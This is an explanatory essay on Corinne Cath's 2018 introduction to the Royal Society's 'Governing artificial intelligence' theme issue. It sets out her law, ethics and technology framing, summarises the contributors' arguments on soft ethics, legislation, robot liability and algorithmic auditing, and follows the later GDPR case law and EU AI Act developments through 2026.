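# Corinne Cath's 2018 introduction to "Governing artificial intelligence" and its theme issue

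## What the 2018 introduction says and how it divides the problem

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, ethical codes, technical measures and institutions that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). In October 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, devoted a theme issue of its journal *Philosophical Transactions A* to the subject. Corinne Cath, then a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote the short introduction, *Governing artificial intelligence*, which contains no experiments or formal argument. She sorts the means of governing AI into law, ethics and technology, points to a weakness in each, and asks who sets the agenda for the debate and who gains from it.

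### Origin and contents

Cath edited the issue with Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, all faculty members at the Oxford Internet Institute, according to the institute's announcement, *Governing artificial intelligence* (2018). Cath explains in her introduction, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, that the articles began as papers at three workshops the editors held in 2017 and 2018 at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI. Quotations from Cath follow the accepted manuscript in Oxford's repository.

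The 2017 workshop was part of the Oxford Internet Institute's project *Ethical Auditing for Accountable Automated Decision-Making*, which ran from December 2016 to October 2017. The project's researchers wanted to know whether designers could build auditing into automated decision systems, so that people would have a trail of evidence to help them understand decisions made about them. Their first example was credit applications.

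The other two workshops took place on successive days in January 2018. The Oxford Internet Institute (2017) announced that the first day would cover which ethical principles should underpin the governance of AI and who should be in charge of making AI a force for good. The second would cover legal and policy mechanisms, and ways of explaining algorithms and holding someone accountable for them. The organisers were worried about automated credit scoring and criminal sentencing, where people had few ways to seek redress. Both involve decisions that institutions make about individuals, and Cath's division of the field reflects that starting point.

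Cath refers to "eight authors" in the abstract, but the issue has eight articles by thirteen people. The first page of Nemitz (2018), *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence*, has the line "One contribution of 9", which includes the introduction. Paul Nemitz worked at the European Commission, while most of the other contributors were academics, including the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka, who wrote *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* (2018).

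| Author | Question | Answer in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi | What should guide digital governance beyond the law in force? | "Soft ethics": what one ought to do over and above legal duties |
| Nemitz | How should a democracy deal with the power of AI companies? | Build human rights, democracy and the rule of law into technology and business |
| Ugo Pagallo | Should robots and AI systems have a legal status of their own? | Be pragmatic, and test new forms of liability by legal experiment |
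| Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards | Can a machine-learning model itself count as personal data? | It can, where an attacker could recover people's data from it |
| Joshua Kroll | Are AI systems too opaque to control? | No; using inadequate technology is malpractice by whoever controls the system |
| Winfield and Jirotka | What would earn public trust in robots and AI? | Ethical governance that carries principles through into standards and regulation |
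| Jaron Harambam, Natali Helberger and Joris van Hoboken | How can readers influence the algorithms that pick their news? | Give them a "voice", meaning some control over the recommender |
| Vidushi Marda | What is missing from India's debate on AI policy? | Social and ethical questions, and an equal place for civil society |

### The setting in 2018

Most of the systems that Cath has in mind use machine learning, which the law professor Ryan Calo defines in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017) as a system's capacity to improve its performance at a task over time. In a common form, the developer supplies past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that were or were not repaid, and the program adjusts a formula until its predictions fit those outcomes. The program then applies this formula, rather than a rule written by the developer, to new cases.

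A formula of this kind may predict well but explain little. The statisticians Sofia Olhede and Patrick Wolfe, in *The growing ubiquity of algorithms in society* (2018), contrast explanatory models, in which a statistician writes down a fairly simple rule for how the data arose, with purely predictive ones, which need only keep the error on future cases low. Neural networks, which became competitive in the mid-2000s thanks to faster computers and more data, are usually predictive. Olhede and Wolfe imagine a hiring algorithm that uses a CV's font as an input. The font might help predict who gets hired, but it might also correlate with gender or ethnicity. If nobody knows what relationship the algorithm relies on, nobody can easily tell whether it is using information that it ought to ignore.

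European law on personal data had also just changed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018, less than five months before the theme issue appeared. It requires anyone who uses information about identifiable people to have a lawful basis, and it gives those people rights over the information. One that bears directly on AI is the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, for instance where the person has consented, but even then the person can ask for a human to step in.

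Scholars disagreed about whether the person could also demand an explanation. Olhede and Wolfe wrote that an organisation had to make one available on request, whereas Cath wrote that such a right was "not yet guaranteed". The question is difficult partly because the regulation's express mention of an explanation is in a recital, a passage in the preamble that helps courts interpret a law but is not binding on its own.

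Two other developments made the subject urgent. In March 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent, and the following month US senators questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Meanwhile, by Cath's count, at least a dozen countries put forward new AI strategies in the first six months of 2018, several of them with public funding, and companies were drawing up their own principles.

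### Three guiding forces and three areas of research

Cath calls law, ethics and technology the "three guiding forces in AI governance". Law means legislation and regulation, such as data protection and liability rules. Ethics covers frameworks, principles and codes of conduct. Technology, for Cath, includes the validation of systems and algorithmic impact assessments, in which a public agency examines the likely effects of a system before using it. An impact assessment is as much an administrative procedure as a technical one, so the categories overlap.

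Following Floridi, Cath holds that the three forces "can be complementary", but describes the debate over "when which approach (or combination of approaches) is most relevant" as unresolved. The introduction therefore gives no test for deciding whether facial recognition, for example, calls for a statute or a code of practice. Cath adds that even if that debate were settled, there would still be the question of whether existing legal and ethical frameworks are broad enough to cover what AI does. Cath gives the example of Veale, Binns and Edwards, who regard European data protection as robust in its principles but think it only partly deals with many of the problems of machine learning.

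Cath also lists three areas of research on which the issue concentrates. "Ethical governance" is by far the broadest. It covers fairness, transparency and privacy, including what to do when the use of AI leads to large-scale discrimination. It also covers how governments and companies use AI to allocate goods and services, and how to respond ethically to job losses from automation. None of the eight articles is about job losses.

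"Explainability and interpretability" concerns how far someone can explain a system's outputs to a person they affect, or understand how the system works. Cath does not separate the two terms. In this scheme, explanations are valuable as a possible means to fairness, transparency and accountability. At the time, it was still unclear what an ideal explanation of an algorithm's decision would contain, and how engineers could make a system produce one.

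"Ethical auditing" is for systems too complex for anyone to rely on interpreting them. An auditor checks a system's inputs and outputs for bias and harm "rather than unpacking how the system functions". In 2018 this was more a research programme than an established practice. A follow-on project at the Oxford Internet Institute, *Ethical auditing for automated decision making* (January 2018 to June 2021), aimed, among other things, to classify the harms an audit should look for and to state how interpretable a system needs to be.

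The three areas of research do not correspond one to one with the forces. No area is named after law. Legal questions fall under explainability, through the right to an explanation, and under ethical governance, since discrimination is a matter for courts as well as philosophers. Explainability is also an engineering problem, and ethical auditing, despite its name, consists largely of testing software. Some of the articles fit the areas poorly too. Pagallo's question about the legal status of robots, for example, clearly belongs to law but only loosely to any of the three areas. The forces are best read as a list of instruments, and the areas as the topics that the workshops happened to take up.

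Cath then reports the contributors' criticisms of existing solutions. Some legal solutions are "too limited in scope". Some ethical solutions rely on ambiguous concepts and have no means of enforcement. Technical approaches risk narrowing social concepts such as fairness "beyond recognition", or reducing transparency to "a box-ticking exercise". In discussing technical approaches, Cath draws on the machine-learning researchers Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, who warned in 2018 that colleagues were using words like "fairness" and "discrimination" for simple statistics. They argued that this confuses researchers, who stop noticing the difference between the statistics and the concepts, and misleads policymakers about how easily engineers can build ethical aims into a system.

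Cath makes these criticisms in a few cautiously worded sentences ("some", "particular", "run the risk") and does not say at that point which laws or codes are at fault. The case for them has to come from the theme issue's articles.

### A refused loan

Cath mentions a loan refusal once, to illustrate the right to an explanation. The same example can illustrate all three forces. Suppose someone applies for a loan online and a program rejects the application within seconds. The bank's developers trained the program on past loans. It estimates the chance of default from the applicant's income, debts, address and payment history, and the bank refuses everyone whose estimated chance is above a certain limit.

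The applicant's legal position is fairly strong, because the GDPR lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of an automated decision with serious effects. The applicant can ask for a member of staff to review the case and can contest the result. If the program puts one ethnic group at a disadvantage without good reason, the bank may also have broken discrimination law. But the GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only those that are fully automated. On the usual reading in 2018, it did not apply if a loan officer had considered the applicant's score before refusing, even if the score was the main reason for the refusal. Cath's phrase about limited scope suggests this sort of gap.

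Ethical questions arise where the law leaves the bank a choice. The law may allow the bank to use an applicant's address, even though an address can be a proxy for ethnicity or poverty. A published promise to lend fairly would not settle what the bank should do, since "fairly" might mean judging everybody by one formula or making sure that people in poor districts can get credit. If the bank breaks a voluntary code, the applicant usually has nobody to complain to.

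Engineers can help with both problems to some extent. They can add a tool that shows the applicant which factors counted most, such as two missed payments. An auditor can submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the address and compare the results, without examining the program's code. But the auditor has to choose a definition of fairness before measuring it.

Suppose 100 people apply for loans from each of two districts, and 80 in the first and 50 in the second would repay. A program that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 80 and 50, which fails the standard of equal approval rates. To meet that standard while making the same 130 loans, the bank would have to approve 65 in each district, turning away 15 people in the first who would have repaid and lending to 15 in the second who would default. Another common standard is that people who would repay should have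 the same chance of a loan wherever they live. The original program meets this standard, but the adjusted one does not. Both standards are simple statistics, and neither shows why fewer people in the second district can repay or whether the terms of the loans were reasonable, which are also questions of fairness.

### Other maps of the field, 2016 to 2018

Cath was one of several people who tried to survey the subject in these years, and their accounts differ a good deal. Cath had already made one attempt with Wachter and other colleagues. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the ‘Good Society’*, compared three reports from October 2016, by the White House, the European Parliament and the British House of Commons. They examined how each report dealt with the idea of a good AI society, what role it gave to government, business and researchers, and where its recommendations needed improvement.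 They judged that all three covered many ethical, social and economic topics adequately, but that none offered an overarching political vision or a long-term strategy. The American report, for example, focused mainly on innovation and gave government only a light role as regulator. In the 2018 introduction, Cath is still interested in who is responsible for governing AI, but does not try to supply the long-term strategy that the reports lacked.

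Olhede and Wolfe wrote their introduction for a different issue of the same journal, published in August 2018, two months before Cath's. Their topics overlap heavily with Cath's: legal and ethical frameworks, bias and transparency, accountability, privacy, and the effect of algorithms on human behaviour. But they start from what algorithms do with data, and they explain how bias gets into a dataset, whereas Cath warns that technical work can narrow the idea of fairness. In one example, residents used mobile phones to report problems with city streets, and the reports reflected where the phones were rather than where the streets were bad.

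Calo's 2017 roadmap is broader. Its five main headings are justice and equity, the use of force, safety and certification, privacy and power, and taxation and the displacement of labour. Fairness, accountability and transparency, the values central to much of Cath's discussion, come under the first. Calo also rejected the vocabulary that Cath would later use. Calo argued that ethics is malleable and has no hard means of enforcement, and that much writing on "governance" assumes that authority will or should pass from the state to others, which tacitly leaves responsibility to industry. Cath shares this concern about industry but still uses "governance". Calo preferred "policy" because it puts the public interest first and allows for new laws without requiring them.

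The introduction contrasts most sharply with Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda from the same university dated 27 August. Dafoe directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks to humanity. He defined the field as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI, meaning systems much more capable and dangerous than those of the day. The agenda has three clusters of research: the technical landscape, the politics of AI, and the institutions people would ideally want. Dafoe names four sources of catastrophe. Surveillance and manipulation could entrench totalitarian rule; AI could unsettle relations between great powers and lead to war; developers could build superhuman systems whose aims do not match human values; and competition could force everyone to give up what they care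 about to keep pace.

Dafoe took the possibility of rapid change seriously, citing a survey in which the median expert gave AI that outperforms humans at every task about a 10% chance of arriving within a decade and 25% within two. Dafoe also warned that such forecasts were not especially reliable, and that focusing on extreme risks did not mean they were likely. Calo, by contrast, called the fear of an existential threat from AI "oddly tenacious", and Olhede and Wolfe complained that such fears crowded out more immediate concerns about privacy and bias. Cath does not take a side. The introduction's 32 references include nothing by Dafoe, although both authors were writing about "AI governance" at Oxford in the same summer. At the end of that year, Dafoe still described the field as "in its infancy" in *GovAI Annual Report 2018*.

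Compared with these works, Cath's framing has large gaps. It omits military uses of AI, competition between states, and systems more capable than those of 2018, and it barely covers how to certify that a system is safe or secure against attack. Cath does acknowledge in one sentence that AI may "behave in unpredicted and potentially harmful ways", but the harms the introduction then describes come from institutions using AI on people or from companies shaping the rules, never from humans losing control of the system itself.

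## Whether ethics or law should govern AI

Cath leaves open when ethics should govern AI and when law should, but four articles in the theme issue offer answers. They differ on how well companies will behave without being forced to, and on how much of the problem existing law already covers.

### From principles to regulation

Winfield and Jirotka treat ethics and law as stages of one process. Somebody states an ethical principle, a standards body turns it into a standard that designers can follow, and a regulator may eventually make the standard compulsory. ISO 13482, for example, is a standard for personal care robots based on the principle that they must be safe. Most standards are voluntary, although a manufacturer that ignored the WiFi standard would sell few products. Governments can also promote a standard without passing a law, by buying only from suppliers that comply with it.

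The British standard BS 8611, published in April 2016, is an example of the middle stage. It lists the ethical hazards of robots, including deception, addiction, loss of privacy and unemployment, and gives designers guidance on assessing and reducing them. By 2018 the engineering association IEEE was also drafting a transparency standard with measurable levels for different groups, such as users and accident investigators. But there was little regulation yet. In a diagram of the process, Winfield and Jirotka put drones, driverless cars and assistive robots under "emerging regulation", each with a question mark.

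Principles, on the other hand, were plentiful. An informal survey by Winfield found ten sets by December 2017, seven of them from that year. The oldest was Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The sets had much in common, such as avoiding harm, respecting human rights and keeping people responsible for what machines do. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena counted 84 documents for *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*. They searched more systematically than Winfield, so the two counts do not show how fast the number grew. No principle appeared in all 84, and documents that shared a principle often differed on what it meant and how to apply it.

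Winfield and Jirotka found little evidence that organisations were putting such principles into practice. They propose five "pillars" for companies that claim to govern themselves ethically:

- publish a code of conduct, and let staff raise concerns without fear of their managers;
- train everyone in ethics and responsible innovation, since appointing an ethics manager is not enough;
- involve people outside the company, assess the ethical risks of every new product and act on the findings;
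- be open about the process, for instance by publishing the membership and remit of any ethics board;
- genuinely value ethical governance, rather than using it as a smokescreen for profit.

An outsider could check most of this list, but Winfield and Jirotka admit that sincerity is hard to demonstrate. The list also sets no penalty for a company that ignores it.

Winfield and Jirotka do not propose ethics as a substitute for law. Their main example of a trusted technology is the airliner, which people trust partly because of strict certification and public investigation of crashes. They suggest a similar regulator for driverless cars. They also cite EU surveys in which the share of people with a positive view of robots fell from 70% in 2012 to 64% in 2014, and 89% wanted the technology carefully managed. They do not explain how an ethical principle becomes a standard, and then a regulation,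 when companies would prefer it to stay voluntary.

### Ethics before and after the law

Floridi (2018), in *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, gives ethics a role both in shaping the law and in guiding conduct beyond it. "Hard ethics" is moral argument that helps to make or change law. It can justify or even require breaking a law, as when Rosa Parks refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. "Soft ethics" concerns what people and organisations ought to do, within the law, beyond what existing regulation requires, without trying to change the regulation or get round it.

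Hard and soft ethics deal with the same moral questions, and Floridi accepts that they are often hard to separate in practice. In the earlier loan example, people who campaign for a ban on using addresses in credit scoring are practising hard ethics. A bank that stops using addresses even though the law allows it is practising soft ethics. A bank that publishes a code to persuade parliament that no ban is needed is doing neither, at least by Floridi's definition, because it is trying to avoid regulation.

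Floridi argues that complying with the law is necessary but insufficient, because the law distinguishes legal actions from illegal ones without identifying the best of the legal ones. Soft ethics can help an organisation decide what to do when rules are unclear, when they leave competing interests to balance, or when it could do more than they require. Floridi thinks that soft ethics can also help interpret the law, including the GDPR's 99 articles and 173 recitals, provided that it is consistent with the values that led legislators to adopt the regulation.

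Soft ethics works only if the action is feasible, the organisation obeys the law, and the law itself respects human rights. Floridi therefore considers it a mistake to rely on soft ethics in China, North Korea or Russia. Even where a state respects human rights, hard ethics may be necessary to change a particular law. For instance, when the American communications regulator dropped its rule that networks must treat all internet traffic alike, campaigners opposed the decision on ethical grounds, and Washington state passed its own law in March 2018. The benefits of soft ethics also depend on public trust, clear responsibilities and accessible means of redress.

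Floridi considers the EU the most suitable place for soft ethics because its legislation normally respects human rights. He is judging the legal system as a whole, but a country with a good human rights record can still lack an adequate rule for a new use of AI. It is unclear from his conditions for soft ethics whether a company's voluntary efforts are enough in that case.

### Nemitz's case for legislation

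Nemitz, who had earlier led the European Commission's work on establishing the GDPR but wrote in a personal capacity, starts from the power of Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon. It has four sources:

- money, which buys political influence as well as promising start-ups;
- control over the infrastructure of public debate, on which election candidates and newspapers depend;
- personal data, from which the companies build profiles of individuals;
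- a dominant position in developing AI and turning it into commercial services.

Nemitz insists on considering the four sources of power together. These companies have the money to lobby legislators, and they also run the services through which voters learn about those legislators. AI strengthens their hold on the markets they already dominate.

This is the background to the charge that company-funded work on AI ethics is a "move of genius" that delays legislation. Nemitz accepts that many people in these companies mean well, but argues that unenforceable codes cannot resolve conflicts of interest between the companies and the public. The evidence is mostly historical. In a case the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2014, Google argued that European data protection law did not apply to its search engine, and that automatic selection of results did not count as processing data. The court rejected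 both arguments. Such cases show companies resisting legal responsibility, but Nemitz does not identify an AI law that an ethics initiative delayed.

Nemitz rejects the common objection that technology changes too fast for legislation, because a law can state its rule in general terms and leave courts to apply it to new cases. For example, if software can recognise people from behind by their body shape and movement, data on their movement becomes personal data under the GDPR without any amendment. Unlike an ethics code, law also has democratic legitimacy and enforcement.

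Nemitz uses the constitutional "principle of essentiality" to decide what needs a law. Under this principle, parliament must legislate on any matter that is essential, either because it concerns people's fundamental rights or because it is important to the state. The next step is to ask whether an existing law already deals with the problem adequately and proportionately, so a new law is not always needed.

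Nemitz considers whether three cases need new law. AI that develops autonomously may make it unclear who is liable for damage, and Nemitz leaves it to a Commission expert group to determine whether existing law is enough. The GDPR already applies to personal data, so no new law is needed there. No law required machines that pass as humans in political debate to disclose that they are machines, even though democracy depends on people knowing whom they are arguing with. Nemitz wants a new law for this case, with penalties for impersonation and responsibilities for whoever runs the major platforms.

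Much therefore depends on how one judges existing law. Nemitz is confident in the GDPR, but Cath reports that Veale, Binns and Edwards have doubts about data protection law. The principle of essentiality cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides can agree that privacy is a fundamental right.

Nemitz also proposes compulsory impact assessment at three levels. At the first, parliaments would study a high-risk technology, ideally before anyone deploys it, to decide what legislation it requires. At the second, developers and users of AI would assess its effects on democracy, the rule of law and fundamental rights, at least where it is used in exercising public power, in politics or in services for general use. They would have to finish the assessment before releasing the system, and publish the result if the system was for government or wide public use. They would face penalties if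 they did not comply. At the third, individuals would have a right to learn how a system affects them, which is closer to a right to an explanation than to an assessment.

### Whether the criticism applies to Floridi

Nemitz objects to ethics as a replacement for law, whereas soft ethics assumes that the law exists and that companies obey it. Nemitz welcomes company ethics that goes beyond legal requirements. In Floridi's terms, Nemitz's article is hard ethics, because it argues for new laws on moral grounds. The two definitions are compatible, and Nemitz's criticism does not apply to soft ethics itself.

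The criticism does apply to one passage. Floridi discusses a House of Lords report which argued that Britain could become a leader in ethical AI, and concludes that fostering an ethical approach within current legislation "may be preferable" to promoting new laws. This goes further than saying that ethics should supplement law, because it gives ethics priority at a time when hardly any law dealt specifically with AI. Nemitz warns against this choice. Floridi's wording is tentative, and the passage would be reasonable if existing law were already adequate, but the article gives only general arguments that it was.

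In the preprint of his article, Floridi also discloses that it is part of research funded by Google, and declares no conflict of interest. Nemitz asks participants in the debate to disclose such support so that readers can take it into account. The funding is a reason to read the passage on new laws carefully, though it does not show that the argument is wrong.

### Electronic persons and legal experiments

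Pagallo's *Apples, oranges, robots* (2018) is about liability, the case that Nemitz left open. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. A group of AI and robotics experts objected in an open letter in April 2018. Pagallo thinks both sides conflated separate legal ideas.

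A legal person, such as a human being or a company, has rights and duties of its own. An accountable agent can create rights and obligations, for example by making a contract, without being a legal person. Enslaved people in ancient Rome were accountable agents in this sense, because they conducted business although the law classed them as things. Something can also be only a source of liability for someone else, as an animal is for its owner. Pagallo finds four mistaken inferences in the debate, all of which come from confusing legal persons with accountable agents.

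| Mistaken inference | Pagallo's reply |
|---|---|
| A robot that can make contracts must be a legal person | The EU itself acted for almost two decades without legal personality |
| A robot that can make contracts ought to be a person, out of respect for its dignity | Contracts are a matter of efficient business; supporters of personhood would first have to show that robots have qualities such as consciousness |
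| A robot that can make contracts should be a person in the way a company is | Registers, insurance or a dedicated fund could make it accountable without personality |
| A robot that nobody can hold accountable cannot be a person, and without personhood it cannot be an agent either | Young children and some rivers have legal personality without such accountability, and an agent need not be a person |

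The dedicated fund is a modern version of the Roman *peculium*, a sum that the head of a household granted to a slave or a son. A shared driverless car might come with a fund for paying the victims of accidents. Pagallo wants to protect people who deal with the machine and to save owners from ruin, but these aims can conflict. If the fund holds €500,000 and a crash causes €800,000 of harm, €300,000 is left uncovered. The victims bear that loss if liability is limited to the fund, unless an insurer or the state pays, but an owner who has to cover it may be ruined.

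Opponents of electronic personhood had raised the related concern that companies would hide behind a robot that was legally responsible but had no money left. Pagallo takes the danger seriously but considers it an empirical question whether registers, insurance and funds can prevent this. For instance, insurers cannot set sensible premiums until they know how often accidents happen and how much they cost.

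Pagallo therefore recommends legal experiments. Japan has created special zones, called *Tokku*, where developers test robots among ordinary people and officials learn which rules are needed. The one in Fukuoka has allowed road tests since 2003. Competition between jurisdictions can serve a similar purpose. In the United States, the number of states with laws on driverless cars rose from seven in 2016 to 21 by February 2018. Pagallo concedes that such competition can leave companies facing inconsistent rules, and treats it as a temporary way to find out what a national law should contain.

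Such experiments are a useful corrective to laws that try to settle every detail in advance, and they need not conflict with Nemitz's position, since a parliament can authorise a test zone. A trial might show how often victims go uncompensated, but under the principle of essentiality parliament would still have to decide how much uncompensated harm is acceptable in return for innovation.

### The proposals and the law in late 2026

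The EU has since adopted the AI Act, a 2024 regulation of AI systems and general-purpose models. It imposes the strictest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Its duties apply in stages, and the Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

Article 50 largely supplies the law that Nemitz wanted on machines that pass as humans. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market, must design any system that talks to people so that they know it is AI, unless this is obvious. The duty is broader than Nemitz's proposal because it is not limited to politics, but narrower because it falls on the provider and not on the platform where the conversation takes place. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying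 to large companies. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, as Mills reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026).

Article 27 resembles the second level of Nemitz's impact assessment. Before using certain high-risk systems, a "deployer", meaning an organisation that uses AI in its work, must assess the effect on fundamental rights. The assessment must state who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how humans will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if things go wrong. The deployer must then notify a public authority. The article covers public bodies, private providers of public services, banks that score credit applicants and insurers that price life or health cover. The bank in the loan example would therefore have to carry out an assessment, but would not have to publish it. Most other private companies would not have to carry one out.

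The bank does not have to do so yet, because a 2026 amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed the duties for most high-risk systems of this kind by 16 months, including those in Article 27. Deployers now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, as Mills explained in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and mainly bought time. Nemitz had expected ethics initiatives to delay the law, but here legislators delayed it themselves, citing simplification and competitiveness.

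The Act also complicates the sequence that Winfield and Jirotka described. Legislators adopted the legal duties first, and European standards bodies then had to write technical standards to help companies meet them. The Commission cited delays in those standards as one reason for the postponement. Legislation has not removed the need for soft ethics either. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, a 2021 paper on the draft Act that Floridi co-wrote, predicted continuing demand for voluntary "ethics-based" audits that go beyond compliance.

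The Act's regulatory sandboxes partly resemble Pagallo's experiments. In a sandbox, a company develops or tests a system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Each member state must set up or join at least one. A company that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith is not fined under the Act, but it remains liable under ordinary law for any damage to others. A sandbox can therefore help a regulator see how the Act's rules work in practice, but it does not test new forms of liability such as Pagallo's fund.

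EU law has not adopted electronic personhood. The expert group that Nemitz mentioned concluded in 2019 that liability did not require it, and the European Parliament abandoned the idea in 2020. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have left responsibility with people and companies but made it easier to sue them. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

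A revised directive on defective products remains, covering products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product and takes into account the effects of a system's continued learning after sale, an issue Pagallo had considered unresolved. But it compensates people only for injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would not help the refused loan applicant. The withdrawn proposal might have helped, since it was not restricted to those kinds of harm. For now the applicant has to rely on the GDPR, discrimination law and national rules on fault.

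## Explaining, auditing and controlling algorithms

The refused loan applicant's legal rights are of little use unless somebody can find out how the program works and whether it treats people fairly. Many writers doubted that anyone could, and called machine-learning systems "black boxes". Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that they were trying to understand these systems in the wrong way.

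### Understanding a system by its design and its results

Kroll calls the idea of an inscrutable system a category error, because it treats the result of people's choices as a property of a machine. If a bank uses a program for lending, somebody there decided to use it and must have had some reason to think it good enough. Others can ask for that reason and test it. If the bank had no reason, or never checked, Kroll would call this malpractice. Outsiders can't understand the system mainly because they lack power, since the bank has the design documents and test results and the applicant does not. Cath cites Kroll to challenge the industry's claim to special expertise.

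The article uses two terms from logic to distinguish two ways of understanding a system. An intensional definition of a set gives the rule for membership, while an extensional definition lists the members. Intensional understanding of a system concerns its goals and design, including who set the requirements and which alternatives they rejected. Extensional understanding concerns its inputs, outputs and effects.

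Kroll imagines a credit model that learns to judge borrowers by their clothes. Good clothes may correlate with a high income, but they do not make anyone creditworthy, and a borrower could dress up to get a loan. A reviewer who knew what the model was for could reject it on those grounds without tracing every calculation.

Kroll's main example of extensional understanding is COMPAS, a program that American courts use when deciding on bail, among other things. It estimates how likely an arrested person is to be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS's ratings with what later happened, and found that the program wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. A wrong rating can force someone to post bail unnecessarily, which Kroll says makes it harder to mount a defence.

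The disparity arises because the groups had different arrest rates and the designers required a given score to mean the same risk for everybody. Suppose two groups have 100 people each. In both groups, police later re-arrest 60% of those rated high-risk and 20% of those rated low-risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rating | 50 people (30 re-arrests) | 25 people (15 re-arrests) |
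| Low-risk rating | 50 people (10 re-arrests) | 75 people (15 re-arrests) |
| People without a re-arrest | 60 | 70 |
| Those among them with a high-risk rating | 20 (33%) | 10 (14%) |

The ratings are equally accurate for both groups in one sense, but a person in group A who stays out of trouble is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk rating as such a person in the other group. ProPublica could find this kind of pattern from the results alone, but explaining it and deciding what to change require knowledge of the program's design. The program also treats re-arrest as a measure of how dangerous somebody is, and that measure is poor if police arrest people in one group more readily for the same behaviour.

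How much an auditor can discover depends on their access to the system. In *Towards algorithm auditing*, Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2024) distinguish seven levels of access, from indirect observation of how a company develops a system to full knowledge of the model. At the third level, an auditor can submit inputs and see the outputs, which is enough to compare approval rates between the two districts in the loan example. At the fourth, the auditor also knows the outcomes, such as who repaid, and can start to check whether people who would repay have an equal chance of a loan. This check is incomplete because nobody knows whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid.

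Kroll accepts that an audit cannot fully reveal how a system works, and that good audit data will not lead to accountability if the authorities fail to act on it. Kroll also concedes that hardly anyone has worked out what a company must do to avoid a charge of malpractice.

### General-purpose models

In his article, Kroll argues that the people who build and use a system are responsible for it, however complicated it is. He also makes the separate claim that the system's mechanisms "can always be examined and explained".

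The second claim looks doubtful for the largest models. No developer can yet fully explain how its own large models produce their outputs, even with full access to them, so secrecy and unequal power cannot account for the difficulty.

The claim about responsibility still holds, because a company can be responsible for releasing something that it cannot fully explain. Kroll says much the same of developers who apply machine learning to data without deciding what the result should capture. But Kroll also wants developers to check a system against a specification, which is harder with a general-purpose model because no single specification covers uses as different as writing poems, fixing software and summarising medical notes. A bank that uses such a model to screen loan applications has a specific purpose and can test the model for it, but the bank did not design the model and may know little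 about the training data. The bank and the developer then each have only some of the reasons that Kroll wants companies to disclose, and each can say that the other is responsible.

### The right to an explanation

Kroll does not think that giving people a right to an explanation of decisions about them would solve these problems. The loan applicant might learn about two missed payments, but not that the bank refuses people from one district unusually often. Explanations also tend to describe how the program calculated a result, not why the bank thought the calculation suitable. Even a wrong result can come with a plausible explanation, which people may believe too readily because it comes from a machine. Kroll would rather make companies disclose their assumptions, design choices and reasons for considering a system adequate.

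Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, had already warned that the search for a right to an explanation could encourage a "transparency fallacy". They saw more promise in other parts of the GDPR, including impact assessments and certification. These are good arguments against relying on explanations alone, but they do not show that the right is worthless. An applicant who learns that a refusal depended on two missed payments can point out that one was somebody else's. The case for explanations from the state is separate, and Nemitz wants public authorities to give reasons for decisions they make with AI.

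In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, three of the theme issue's four editors, argued that the GDPR contained no right to explanation, because its binding articles required only general information about how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that year that those articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", and that information is meaningful only if it helps people to use their other rights. Cath's statement that the right was "not yet guaranteed" fairly summarised the position in 2018.

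The EU's Court of Justice has since decided two cases on credit scoring. In December 2023, in a case involving the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The rule on automated decisions can therefore apply even when a loan officer looks at the score before refusing a loan, which closes much of the gap described earlier.

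The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, a kind of explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed in 2017. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

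The ruling largely settles the dispute over the GDPR in favour of a right to an explanation. It also fits Kroll's point that people can have a full description of a mechanism and still not understand the decision. But it gives the customer no right to see how the agency treats other people, so it does not address Kroll's objection about groups.

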